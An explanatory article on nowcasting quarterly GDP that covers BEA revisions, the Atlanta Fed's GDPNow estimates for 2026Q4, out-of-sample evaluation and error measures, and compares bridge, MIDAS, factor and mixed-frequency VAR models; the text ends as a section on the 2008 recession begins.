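# Nowcasting quarterly GDP and the effect of the pandemic on model rankings

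## Why GDP is estimated before it is published, and how the estimates are scored

A nowcast of gross domestic product (GDP) is an estimate, made before the official figure is published, of how fast an economy is growing in the current quarter or grew in the quarter that just ended. Central banks are the main users because they have to set interest rates when the latest official GDP figure is months old. Nowcasting models use indicators, which are data series published sooner or more often than GDP, such as industrial production, payrolls and business surveys. Forecasters choose among the many models by testing them on past quarters. Including the quarters of 2020 and 2021, when the COVID-19 pandemic caused record swings in GDP, often changes how the models rank in these tests.

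### Quarterly growth and its revisions

GDP is the market value of all the final goods and services that labour and capital within a country produce in a given period. In the United States the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles it. The growth rate in the headlines is the percentage change in real GDP (GDP after adjustment for inflation) from one quarter to the next, with regular seasonal movements taken out. The BEA also annualises the rate: it reports how much GDP would change over a year if the quarter's pace lasted for four quarters. With g for the quarterly rate and G for the annualised one, both as fractions:

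G = (1 + g)⁴ − 1

g = (1 + G)^(1/4) − 1

US GDP fell at an annual rate of 32.9% in the second quarter of 2020 (2020Q2), according to BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2020 (Advance Estimate) and Annual Update* (2020). At that rate, output after a year would be 0.671 times its starting level. The fourth root of 0.671 is about 0.905, so output was about 9.5% lower than in the previous quarter, not a third lower. Dividing the annual rate by four would give a fall of 8.2%. This shortcut is accurate enough for ordinary quarters. For example, an annual rate of 4.3% is a quarterly rate of 1.1% by either method. European statistical offices usually headline the quarterly rate, so an average error of 2 points in a study of US growth is about as large as one of 0.5 point in a study of the euro area.

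The BEA publishes advance, second and third estimates of each quarter's GDP about one, two and three months after the quarter ends. It cannot publish a full count sooner because shops, factories and customs offices report with delays, and annual surveys and tax data take much longer. The earliest figures rest on partial and preliminary data, and on trend projections where there are no data yet (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024, *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*). The first estimate can also take longer than a month. After the government shutdown of October and November 2025, the BEA replaced the advance and second estimates for 2025Q3 with a single "initial" estimate, published in December (*Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)*, 2025).

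The BEA continues to revise its GDP estimates for years. Each September it adds data from slower sources and revises several past years at once. The 2026 update covered every quarter from 2021Q1 to 2026Q1, according to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026). About every five years, a comprehensive update also changes definitions and methods, and revises earlier years as well.

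Fixler and colleagues found that from 1999 to 2022, the advance estimate of real GDP growth differed from the latest estimate by an average of 1.2 percentage points, ignoring sign. With sign, the average revision was zero, so the advance estimates were imprecise but not biased up or down. Much of the revision comes after the third estimate. BEA's *Comparisons of Revisions to Real GDP* (2023) reports an average change of only 0.5 point from the advance to the second estimate and 0.6 point from the advance to the third.

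Growth estimates for individual quarters can change substantially after they are first published. BEA (2026) cut its estimate for 2025Q4 from an initial 1.4% to 0.7% in March 2026, and the chart in Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows 0.2% after the September update. The estimate for 2020Q2 changed less in proportion to its size, from −32.9% to −31.4% two months later in BEA's *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), Corporate Profits (Revised), and GDP by Industry* (2020).

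### A nowcast in progress: GDPNow for 2026Q4

The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's nowcasting model, GDPNow, imitates the BEA's own procedure (*GDPNow*, 2026). It forecasts 13 components of GDP separately, including consumer spending and exports, and adds them up. Bridge equations (quarterly regressions on monthly data averaged to quarters) link the components to their monthly sources. If a month's data are still missing, the model forecasts them first. Staff do not adjust the nowcasts using their own judgement, and they do not change the code between a quarter's first nowcast and the release of the advance estimate.

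GDPNow estimates quarterly GDP from monthly data, which makes it a mixed-frequency model. Other models of this type also use weekly or daily data, such as unemployment benefit claims or share prices.

The monthly series don't all end in the same month, either. On 4 December 2026, the newest employment figures and the newest Institute for Supply Management (ISM) survey of factories covered November. Data on retail sales, housing starts and consumer spending ended in October, and no series yet covered December. Forecasters call this uneven end of a dataset the ragged edge. Siliverstovs (2021), in *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality*, attributes it to differences in release dates and publication lags, since a number released at the end of a month may cover that month, the one before, or an earlier one.

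Each release fills in a little of the edge, and the nowcast moves. These are the main entries for 2026Q4 in the Atlanta Fed's *GDPNow Estimate for 2026* (2026), as annualised growth rates:

| Date | Estimate (%) | Releases taken in |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October | 3.2 | First nowcast of the quarter |
| 2 November | 3.7 | ISM manufacturing survey, construction spending |
| 18 November | 3.2 | Housing starts |
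| 25 November | 2.9 | Revised 2026Q3 GDP, personal income and spending, others |
| 27 November | 1.9 | Advance economic indicators |
| 1 December | 3.1 | ISM manufacturing survey, construction spending |
| 3 December | 2.7 | ISM services survey, car sales |
| 4 December | 1.8 | Employment report |

Trade caused the full-point fall on 27 November. The advance economic indicators, an early report on goods trade and inventories, raised the model's estimate of import growth from 8.2% to 19.3%. GDP counts only domestic output, so imports are subtracted, and the contribution of net exports to growth fell from −0.54 to −1.95 points. The estimate for equipment investment rose at the same time, presumably because many of the imports were machinery, and this added about half a point to the GDP estimate.

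The rebound on 1 December is odder because about two thirds of it came from consumer spending, which neither a factory survey nor a construction report measures. Estimated growth in consumer spending rose from 2.1% to 3.3%, probably because the strong survey raised the model's forecasts of other series for November and December, the months with missing data. Three days later, the employment report brought the estimate back down to 2.1%.

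The dates in the table are those of the data releases, and some of the entries appear on the bank's website only at its next scheduled update. EconoTimes' *Atlanta Fed GDPNow Rises to 3.1% for Q4 2026 U.S. Growth* (2026) reports a rise from 2.9% on 25 November to 3.1% on 1 December but does not mention the 1.9% nowcast in between. The nowcasts generally become more accurate as more of the quarter's monthly data arrive, but the Atlanta Fed warns that the error can still be substantial just before the advance estimate.

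The entry for 25 November is a GDP revision, not a monthly indicator. The BEA raised its figure for 2026Q3 growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, mostly because of stronger business investment and consumer spending, as Brown reported. Until then every forecaster had been working with 3.4%. Economists call the data as they stood on a given past date a vintage. Anyone testing in 2030 how well a model would have done in mid-November 2026 has to give it the vintage with 3.4%, because the revised figure did not yet exist.

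### How an out-of-sample test works

A model can fit the past closely and still predict badly, since a regression with enough indicators will also match the accidents of its own sample. Forecasters therefore score a model on quarters that played no part in fitting it. With dates chosen only for illustration, an out-of-sample test runs like this:

1. Split the data. If they run from 1985Q1 to 2019Q4, the quarters up to 2004Q4 can serve as the first estimation sample and the 60 quarters from 2005Q1 as the evaluation sample.
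2. Estimate the model on 1985Q1 to 2004Q4.
3. Predict 2005Q1, using only the indicators available on a fixed date, say one week before the advance estimate. Keep the prediction.
4. Add 2005Q1 to the estimation sample, estimate the model again and predict 2005Q2.
5. Repeat up to 2019Q4, then compare the 60 predictions with published GDP.

The fixed date in the third step matters because an accuracy figure for a model means little without the point in the quarter at which the nowcasts were made. Siliverstovs studied the nowcasts of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which come from a dynamic factor model, in which a few unobserved common factors drive many indicators and GDP. For each quarter he collected 21 weekly nowcasts, starting 20 weeks before the advance estimate, and scored each week separately. For 2009Q3 the nowcast was −1.76% on 29 May 2009 and 5.1% on 30 October. On 29 May the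 newest official GDP figure was for 2009Q1, so the model had to forecast two quarters ahead. By September the 2009Q2 figure was out, and the model had to forecast only one quarter ahead.

The fourth step uses an expanding window, in which the estimation sample keeps all its old quarters and grows. In a rolling window the sample has a fixed length, so each new quarter replaces the oldest. Expanding windows give more data and steadier coefficients, but rolling windows adapt faster after a structural break, meaning a change in the relation between indicators and GDP or in the size of the shocks. An expanding window that includes 2020Q2 also keeps it permanently, whereas a 60-quarter rolling window drops it when the forecaster estimates GDP for 2035Q3.

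A real-time test uses, at each step, the data vintage available on that date. A pseudo-real-time test uses today's revised data and removes only the months that would not yet have been available. It is much easier to run, because full archives of old vintages do not exist for every country and series. But the revised data are cleaner than any forecaster had at the time, and using them can favour models that rely on heavily revised series over models that rely on surveys, which change little after publication.

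Even a strict real-time test involves some hindsight, because the person choosing the indicators already knows what happened. Only nowcasts published at the time avoid this. The New York Fed's public record began in 2016, and its staff simulated the nowcasts for 2002 to 2015 retrospectively. GDPNow has run live since 2014Q2.

### Error measures and benchmarks

Write yₜ for published growth in quarter t and ŷₜ for the nowcast. The error is eₜ = yₜ − ŷₜ, so a positive error means that the nowcast was too low. Over n quarters the usual summaries are:

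- Bias = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n
- Mean absolute error (MAE) = (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / n
- Mean squared error (MSE) = (e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n
- Root mean squared error (RMSE) = √MSE
- Relative RMSE = RMSE of the model / RMSE of a benchmark

Bias shows whether a model's estimates tend to be too high or too low, but large errors of opposite sign cancel out. The MAE counts every point of error equally. The RMSE is in the same units as growth but gives large errors extra weight, because it squares errors before averaging them. A relative RMSE below one means the model had a smaller RMSE than the benchmark. Some studies report relative MSE instead, which makes the same gain look bigger, because halving the MSE lowers the RMSE by only 29%.

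The benchmark is normally a model that uses nothing except past GDP. The simplest is the historical mean, yₜ = α + εₜ, where εₜ is the unpredictable part. Its prediction for every quarter is the average growth rate so far. The other standard choice is an autoregression, which also uses the latest quarters. With two lags it is

yₜ = α₀ + α₁yₜ₋₁ + α₂yₜ₋₂ + εₜ

and forecasters call it an AR(2). Neither benchmark takes in any news between GDP releases, so the comparison measures what the monthly indicators add. The choice between the two affects the result. In the economic expansions between 2002 and 2019, Siliverstovs found, the MSE of the AR(2) was up to 20% higher than that of the historical mean. A nowcasting model could look better over those quarters just because its author had picked the AR(2).

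Here is an invented example, with annualised growth in percent and a historical mean that stays at 2.5 for simplicity:

| Quarter | Published growth | Nowcast | Nowcast error | Historical mean | Benchmark error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 2.5 | −4.5 |

The nowcast has a bias of −0.5, an MAE of 1.0 and an RMSE of 1.0. The benchmark has a bias of −1.5 and an MAE of 1.75. Its squared errors are 0.25, 0.25, 2.25 and 20.25, which average 5.75, so its RMSE is 2.40. The relative RMSE is 1.0 / 2.40, or 0.42, so the nowcasting model looks much better.

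Without the fourth quarter, the benchmark's RMSE is 0.96 and the relative RMSE is 1.04, so the benchmark is more accurate than the nowcasting model. The nowcasting model was no more accurate in the fourth quarter than in the others, but the benchmark's error in that quarter was so large that it accounts for 88% of the benchmark's total squared error. With so few quarters, the result with or without the fourth quarter could also be due to chance, which is why many studies add a significance test.

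All these measures depend on which release of GDP is used as yₜ. EconoTimes reported that GDPNow's final estimate for 2026Q3 was 3.3%. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reported growth of 3.4%, so the nowcast's error was 0.1 point. The error was 1.0 point against the second estimate, released four weeks later, which makes the nowcast's contribution to an MSE 100 times as large.

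The Atlanta Fed scores GDPNow against the BEA's first, or advance, estimates. Siliverstovs used the second estimates for his main results and checked them against the advance, third and latest figures. In the data of Fixler and colleagues for 1999 to 2022, revisions from the advance to the latest estimate had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.56 points, so a forecaster who had predicted every advance estimate perfectly would still have had an RMSE of about 1.56 against the latest data. A bond trader cares about the number released on the day, so the advance estimate is the natural target. A central bank has more reason to want the later figure, although part of the revision comes from changes in definitions that no indicator could have predicted.

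## Models that join monthly data to quarterly GDP, 1996 to 2015

Quarterly GDP has one growth figure for every three monthly values of an indicator, and the newest month or two are often still missing. Between 1996 and 2015 economists developed four main kinds of model to deal with this: bridge equations, MIDAS regressions, dynamic factor models and mixed-frequency vector autoregressions (VARs). The models differ in how they weight the months of a quarter and how they handle missing ones.

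### Bridge equations

To estimate a bridge equation, like those in GDPNow, the forecaster first averages the monthly indicator over the quarter. Write x₁,ₜ, x₂,ₜ and x₃,ₜ for the indicator in the first, second and third month of quarter t. Then

x̄ₜ = (x₁,ₜ + x₂,ₜ + x₃,ₜ) / 3

yₜ = α + βx̄ₜ + εₜ

The forecaster estimates α and β by ordinary least squares (OLS), which minimises the sum of squared errors over past quarters. Versions used in practice include several indicators, and often past values of both the indicators and GDP. Foroni and Marcellino (2013), in *A survey of econometric methods for mixed-frequency data*, point out that forecasters choose the indicators because they carry timely information, without claiming that they cause GDP to move.

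Halfway through a quarter, x̄ₜ does not exist yet. The usual remedy is a separate monthly autoregression for the indicator, such as

xₘ = c + φxₘ₋₁ + uₘ

where m counts months. The forecaster uses it to predict the missing months, averages the actual and predicted values, and puts the result into the quarterly equation. Any error in the predicted months goes straight into the nowcast. Diron (2008) broke down the errors of euro area bridge equations using four years of data vintages. According to the survey, most of the error came from predicting the indicators, and data revisions accounted for only a small share.

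The method grew out of work at the US Federal Reserve banks. Ingenito and Trehan (1996), in *Using monthly data to predict quarterly output*, searched more than 30 variables for the best predictors of current-quarter GDP and chose consumption and payroll employment. Chin and Miller (1996), in *Using Monthly Data to Improve Quarterly Model Forecasts*, kept the Minneapolis Fed's quarterly VAR, built a monthly model beside it, and combined the two sets of forecasts using the weights that gave the greatest accuracy. The improvement over the quarterly model was statistically significant, and the combined forecasts matched the accuracy of the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters. Stark (2000) also fed monthly data into a quarterly US model and reportedly found that the gains were largest in recessions.

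Baffigi, Golinelli and Parigi gave bridge models their standard form in *Real-time GDP forecasting in the euro area*, a Bank of Italy paper from 2002 that was published in a journal in 2004. They compared bridge models with purely statistical models and a small structural model, for the euro area and its main countries. According to the survey, the bridge models always forecast better, provided that at least some of the indicators were available for the quarter being forecast. Equations for total GDP also did better than separate equations for consumption, investment and the other spending components. GDPNow uses separate equations.

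A forecaster who uses a bridge equation treats α, β and φ as constant. They therefore assume that a one-point fall in a business survey goes with the same loss of GDP growth in every quarter, and that the survey returns to normal at the same pace after every shock.

### MIDAS regressions

Averaging discards the order of the months. An indicator that rises through the quarter can have the same average as one that falls. Mixed-data sampling (MIDAS), which Ghysels, Santa-Clara and Valkanov (2004), in *The MIDAS Touch*, introduced, keeps the monthly values separate. If m is the newest month with data, the regression is

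yₜ = β₀ + β₁(w₀xₘ + w₁xₘ₋₁ + w₂xₘ₋₂ + …) + εₜ

The weights add up to one and lie on a smooth curve. The most common curve is the exponential Almon lag, in which the weight on the value k months back is

wₖ = exp(θ₁k + θ₂k²) / Σⱼ exp(θ₁j + θ₂j²)

where the sum runs over all the months in the regression, from j = 0 to the oldest, j = K. Take three months with θ₁ = 0.3 and θ₂ = −0.4. The numerators are exp(0) = 1 for the newest month, exp(−0.1) = 0.905 for the one before and exp(−1) = 0.368 for the oldest. They add up to 2.273, and dividing by this total gives the second row below. The other rows come from different values of θ₁ and θ₂.

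| θ₁ | θ₂ | Newest month | One month back | Two months back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.440 | 0.398 | 0.162 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.274 | 0.452 | 0.274 |

With both parameters at zero and all three months available, MIDAS reproduces the simple average of the bridge equation. With only three months, the curve doesn't reduce the number of parameters, since two parameters can produce any three positive weights that add up to one. It does when there are many lags. In *Forecasting and nowcasting real GDP* (Jansen, Jin and de Winter, 2012), which compares eleven models, K is 12, so two parameters determine 13 weights. With daily data they can determine hundreds. Because exponentials are always positive, the curve makes every month affect GDP in the same direction, however many lags there are.

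The parameters θ₁ and θ₂ enter the equation nonlinearly, so their best values can't be calculated with a formula like the one for OLS. The computer has to search for them by nonlinear least squares, starting from several initial guesses.

MIDAS does not require predictions of missing months, so it avoids the errors of a separate indicator forecast. If only the first month of the quarter is available, the forecaster regresses GDP on the indicator up to the first month of each past quarter. When the second month arrives, the forecaster estimates another regression with the data shifted by one month. Each point in the quarter therefore has its own equation, and the nowcast can change from one month to the next partly because the equation has changed.

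Ghysels and his co-authors first used MIDAS to predict the volatility of share prices. Clements and Galvão (2008) applied it to GDP. They found that simply adding past GDP growth to the regression, as λyₜ₋₁, makes the indicator's effect on GDP repeat every three months, a seasonal pattern that may not exist in the data. Their version, AR-MIDAS, removes the repetition by replacing each indicator value xₘ₋ₖ with xₘ₋ₖ − λxₘ₋ₖ₋₃.

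Both versions use the same β₀, β₁ and weight shape for every quarter in the estimation sample. If GDP usually responds to an indicator over several months, the regression therefore spreads the effect over several months even in a quarter when GDP responds immediately.

### One indicator in a bridge equation and in U-MIDAS

Unrestricted MIDAS, or U-MIDAS, drops the curve and gives each month its own coefficient:

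yₜ = β₀ + b₁x₁,ₜ + b₂x₂,ₜ + b₃x₃,ₜ + εₜ

An unrestricted MIDAS regression can be estimated by OLS, and its coefficients can be negative. Koenig, Dolmas and Piger used such a regression in 2003, but Foroni, Marcellino and Schumacher were the first to study it systematically.

Here is an invented example. The indicator is a business survey, measured as its distance from its normal level, and GDP growth is the quarterly rate in percent. Suppose the estimates are:

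- Bridge equation: ŷ = 0.4 + 0.3x̄, which puts a weight of 0.10 on each month
- U-MIDAS: ŷ = 0.4 + 0.15x₁ + 0.10x₂ + 0.05x₃

The larger weight on the first month is plausible if the survey tracks monthly growth. Growth in the first month raises output in all three months of the quarter, while growth in the last month raises it only in that month.

| Survey in months 1, 2 and 3 | Average | Bridge nowcast (%) | U-MIDAS nowcast (%) |
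|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0, 0, −6 | −2 | −0.20 | 0.10 |

With these coefficients, the U-MIDAS nowcast minus the bridge nowcast is 0.05(x₁ − x₃), so the two agree when the survey has the same value in the first and third months. In ordinary quarters, surveys move little within three months, so the two nowcasts are nearly the same. In the last row, the survey collapses in the third month, and the bridge equation predicts a fall in GDP while U-MIDAS predicts slight growth.

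The second row also shows how the two methods handle a missing month. Before the third survey comes out, the forecaster has only the first two readings, 0 and 1. If the survey normally keeps 80% of its distance from normal from one month to the next, the bridge forecaster fills in 0.8 for the third month, so the average is 0.6 and the nowcast is 0.58%. The U-MIDAS forecaster instead estimates a regression without the third month. The coefficient on the second month rises from 0.10 to about 0.14, because that month also helps predict the missing one, and the nowcast is 0.54%. When the third survey comes in at 2, the bridge nowcast rises to 0.70% and the U-MIDAS nowcast to 0.60%.

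In *Unrestricted mixed data sampling (MIDAS)*, Foroni, Marcellino and Schumacher (2015) found in simulations that U-MIDAS was more accurate than ordinary MIDAS when the two frequencies were close, as with months and quarters, and less accurate when they were far apart. U-MIDAS also did well in nowcasts of euro area and US GDP with monthly indicators. According to the 2013 survey, however, the GDP results depended on the evaluation sample, and Jansen and colleagues got larger errors from unrestricted weights than from the Almon curve for the euro area and most of the five countries they studied. With up to 12 monthly lags of each indicator, unrestricted regressions had many more coefficients to estimate from the same quarters.

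### Dynamic factor models

Quarterly GDP series are too short for a regression with dozens of indicators. More than half the world's countries have fewer than 100 GDP observations, according to *GDP Nowcasting Performance of Traditional Econometric Models vs Machine-Learning Algorithms* (Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn, 2025), and no country has many more than 300. Economists can instead estimate a small model for each indicator and average the nowcasts, which is called pooling, or summarise the indicators before relating them to GDP.

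Giannone, Reichlin and Small (2008) took the second course, in the paper that brought the word "nowcasting" into economics. Indicators tend to rise and fall together, so a few unobserved common factors can account for much of their movement. The model has a measurement equation and a transition equation:

xₘ = Λfₘ + ξₘ

fₘ = A₁fₘ₋₁ + … + Aₚfₘ₋ₚ + Bηₘ

In the measurement equation, xₘ is the list of all the indicators in month m, and fₘ is the much shorter list of factors. The matrix Λ holds the loadings, which are the amounts by which each indicator moves when a factor rises by one unit. The rest of each indicator's movement, ξₘ, is particular to that series, like the effect of a strike on car production. The transition equation describes how the factors develop from month to month, with ηₘ as the new shocks and B as their effect on the factors. A bridge equation then relates quarterly GDP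 to the factors, averaged over the quarter:

yₜ = α + β′f̄ₜ + εₜ

The estimation has to deal with unobserved factors and a ragged edge at the same time. The method of Doz, Giannone and Reichlin, which the 2008 paper uses, goes like this:

1. Cut the dataset back to the last month for which every indicator is available, and extract its principal components. These are the weighted averages of the indicators that account for most of their joint variation, and they serve as a first estimate of the factors.
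2. Regress each indicator on these factors to get the loadings Λ and the variance of each ξ.
3. Estimate a VAR on the factors to get the matrices A and B.
4. Hold all these numbers fixed, go back to the full dataset with its ragged edge, and estimate the factors again with the Kalman filter.

The Kalman filter estimates something unobserved from noisy data that arrive over time. It keeps a current estimate of the factors and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty, and uses the estimate to predict each coming release. When the release comes out, the filter adjusts its estimate of the factors by a fraction of the difference between the published and predicted figures. The GDP equation turns this change into a revision of the nowcast, so even a very weak employment figure leaves the nowcast unchanged if the model predicted it exactly.

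The fraction is called the gain. For one factor and one indicator it is

gain = Pλ / (λ²P + R)

where P is the variance of the factor estimate before the release, λ is the indicator's loading and R is the variance of the movement particular to the indicator. Suppose P = 0.5, λ = 0.8 and R = 0.36. The gain is 0.59, so a surprise of one unit raises the factor by 0.59. If each unit of the factor is worth 0.3 point of GDP growth, the nowcast rises by 0.18 point. The release also makes the factor estimate more certain, and P falls to 0.26. A second indicator of exactly the same quality, with a surprise of the same size, then has a gain of 0.40 and moves the nowcast by only 0.12 point. This is why early releases such as surveys can move a nowcast more than better data that arrive weeks later.

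When a monthly figure is not yet available, the filter skips it and estimates the factors from the other series and the transition equation. Giannone and his co-authors tested this by adding US data to the model in the order of a typical release calendar, and the nowcast became more precise with every block of releases. Bańbura and Rünstler (2011) later included GDP in the system as an unobserved monthly series. Several euro area central banks adopted this version, according to Jansen and colleagues.

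This model has more constants than a bridge equation: the loadings, the dynamics of the factors, the link to GDP and the variances of the shocks. The gain depends on these constants and on which data are available, but not on the surprise's size. A surprise 20 times the normal size therefore moves the nowcast 20 times as far, even when it probably reflects something odd in that one series. Letting the variances change or adding terms for outliers can reduce this problem, but the standard models of the time did neither.

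### Mixed-frequency VARs

A mixed-frequency VAR also treats monthly GDP growth as an unobserved series, but it has no factors. GDP and the indicators form one monthly system in which each variable depends on the past of all of them. Zadrozny had proposed the idea in 1988, and Mariano and Murasawa (2010) worked out the version that most later studies used. Let y*ₘ be the unobserved growth of GDP from one month to the next, and put it in a list zₘ together with the indicators. Then

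zₘ = c + Φ₁zₘ₋₁ + … + Φₚzₘ₋ₚ + uₘ

where uₘ has a constant covariance matrix Σ. If m is the last month of a quarter, published quarterly growth is approximately

yₘ = ⅓y*ₘ + ⅔y*ₘ₋₁ + y*ₘ₋₂ + ⅔y*ₘ₋₃ + ⅓y*ₘ₋₄

The weights come from comparing average output in one quarter with average output in the quarter before. If output grows by 0.3% in the first month of a quarter and is otherwise flat, that quarter's growth is 0.3%. If it grows by 0.3% in the last month instead, growth is 0.1% in that quarter and 0.2% in the next.

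The Kalman filter fills in monthly GDP and any missing indicator values together, so that each helps to estimate the other. The estimates of y* are also useful as a monthly GDP series, which bridge and MIDAS regressions do not produce. However, a system of N variables with p lags has N²p coefficients, whereas a further indicator in a MIDAS regression adds only three. Mariano and Murasawa found that maximum likelihood, the standard way of estimating such a system, can fail to converge when there are many coefficients. They therefore used the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating the missing data and estimating the coefficients.

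Schorfheide and Song, in a paper circulated in 2011 and published in a journal in 2015, used Bayesian methods to make larger systems practical. Their system had 11 US variables, three of them quarterly, and therefore 121 coefficients for every lag, far too many to estimate freely. They started from a Minnesota prior, which assumes that each variable follows a random walk, so its best forecast is its latest value. The estimates move away from this assumption only where the evidence is strong. The computer draws possible values for the missing monthly data and then for the coefficients, repeating both steps thousands of times, and the spread of the results shows how uncertain the nowcast is. In a real-time test, the monthly data reduced the RMSE significantly at short horizons compared with a quarterly VAR, and the improvement grew as more of the quarter's data came in.

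The matrices Φ and Σ are constant, so the indicators' links with each other and with GDP have to stay stable. Because all the equations belong to one system, a change in the behaviour of one indicator can also distort the estimates for the others.

### Early comparisons of the models

Economists compared the models on past data because they could not determine from theory which was best. Foroni and Marcellino explain in their survey that no method can beat the Kalman filter if the monthly system is correctly specified and its parameters are known. But nobody knows the correct monthly system, and a MIDAS regression has fewer parts that can be wrong.

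*MIDAS vs. mixed-frequency VAR* (Kuzin, Marcellino and Schumacher, 2011) compares the two approaches for the euro area, and the working-paper version, *MIDAS versus mixed-frequency VAR* (2009), gives the details. The data start in 1992 and include about 20 monthly indicators. The evaluation was in pseudo-real time, with an expanding window, and covered 1999Q4 to 2008Q1 (34 quarters). Each model contained a single indicator and produced nine predictions for each quarter, one a month. The benchmark was the historical mean, because it beat an autoregression in this sample, as it did in Siliverstovs' data for US expansions.

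The table gives the MSE relative to the benchmark, averaged over all the indicators. A horizon of one to three months means the prediction was made during the quarter being predicted, and one month means it was made in that quarter's last month.

| Horizon (months) | MIDAS | AR-MIDAS | Mixed-frequency VAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
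| 4 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 0.99 |

AR-MIDAS was the most accurate model up to four months ahead, and the mixed-frequency VAR was the most accurate from five months on. AR-MIDAS had a substantial advantage in the last month of the quarter, when its relative MSE was 0.62, equivalent to a relative RMSE of 0.79. The VAR's advantage at long horizons is less impressive, because it barely beat the benchmark, which predicts the average growth rate. The forecasts of a stable VAR approach that average anyway as the horizon lengthens. AR-MIDAS did worse than the benchmark at these horizons.

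The choice of indicator also greatly affected accuracy. Even among the 24 best models, the relative MSE of AR-MIDAS in the last month ranged from 0.47, with an index of industrial raw material prices, to 0.79. Seventeen of the 24 were MIDAS models of either type and seven were VARs. Pooling the forecasts of all the indicators narrowed the gap between the methods. The relative MSE was then 0.54 for AR-MIDAS and 0.60 for the VAR in the last month, and 0.75 and 0.74 one month earlier. These rankings are for a calm period, because the evaluation sample ended just before the 2008 recession had much effect on euro area GDP.

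Foroni and Marcellino (2014), in *A comparison of mixed frequency approaches for nowcasting Euro area macroeconomic aggregates*, added bridge equations to the comparison and used a much larger set of monthly indicators to nowcast euro area GDP and its components, again in pseudo-real time. AR-MIDAS beat the mixed-frequency VAR at most horizons, and the bridge equations, the oldest and simplest of the three, did well overall. They also found that pooling was better than most single-indicator models and that factor models were better still. The working-paper version, *A Comparison of Mixed Frequency Approaches for Modelling Euro Area Macroeconomic Variables* (Foroni and Marcellino, 2012), reports that the monthly data mattered more in the financial crisis than in stable periods.

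The comparison by Jansen and colleagues has the most models. They used 72 monthly indicators for the euro area and five of its countries, and scored the predictions over 63 quarters, from 1996Q1 to 2011Q3, which include the 2008 recession. Except in the factor models, they made one prediction per indicator and pooled them, with more weight on indicators that had done well in the past four quarters. These are the relative RMSEs for the euro area, with an autoregression as the benchmark:

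| Model | Quarter before | During the quarter | After the quarter, before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge equation | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| MIDAS | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| AR-MIDAS | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Mixed-frequency VAR | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Static factor model | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Dynamic factor model | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The static factor model uses the same kind of factors as the dynamic factor model but has no transition equation. During the quarter, the benchmark's RMSE was 0.60 point of quarterly growth, the dynamic factor model's was about 0.41 point and the bridge equation's was about 0.51. In each of the five countries, the dynamic factor model had the lowest relative RMSE of all the models during the quarter, between 0.69 and 0.73.

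Part of this lead may come from the design of the test. Jansen and colleagues chose the number of factors that gave the lowest RMSE over the whole evaluation sample, so the factor models benefited from knowledge of the quarters they were predicting. They chose the lags of the forecasting equations from past data alone. They say that the standard criteria for choosing the number of factors from past data led to less accurate forecasts, but they do not print those results. The lead is still large, and earlier studies in the 2013 survey also found factor models better than averages of bridge equations.

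### What forecasters believed by 2015

Economists agreed that monthly data improved nowcasts of the current quarter but helped little beyond the next quarter. For the current quarter, most of the evidence favoured methods that used many indicators, through either factors or pooling. Among the smaller models, AR-MIDAS did well at short horizons and the mixed-frequency VAR did well at longer ones. Few economists thought that one model was best everywhere, a view that Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn describe as the consensus of the literature.

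The Atlanta Fed's GDPNow uses bridge equations, which are easier to explain than the New York Fed's factor model because readers can trace each number in the nowcast to its source. The Bank of England runs several kinds of model side by side.

Many forecasters also thought that pseudo-real-time tests were good enough to rank models. Kuzin and colleagues expected that using real vintages would change little, because revisions to euro area GDP had been small after 2000. Foroni and Marcellino reached the same conclusion in 2012 after repeating their own comparison with real-time data. Forecasters worried more about whether the coefficients were stable. Kuzin and colleagues recommended pooling partly because earlier work had found that the best indicators for euro area GDP changed over time.

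## What the 2008 recession showed about model rankings

Most of the rankings in the early comparisons used a single average error over all the quarters in the evaluation sample. After the recession of 2008 and 2009, some economists began to compute separate averages for recessions and expansions. They found that most of the advantage of models with monthly indicators over simple benchmarks came from a handful of recession quarters. The rankings of some models also depended on which quarters were included.

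### Separate scores for recessions and expansions

*Forecasting Output* (Chauvet and Potter, 2013) compared the main models of US GDP growth over 1992Q1 to 2010Q4, giving each model only the data available at the time. The simplest model, an AR(2), used only past GDP. Two others did too, but allowed growth to behave differently in recessions. One added a term for how far output had fallen below its earlier peak. The other was a Markov-switching model, which assumes that the economy moves between regimes with different average growth and estimates the probability of each regime from the data. The larger models were VARs, a dynamic factor model with Markov switching, and a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, which derives its equations from a theory of how households and firms behave. The comparison also included the Blue Chip survey of professional forecasters.

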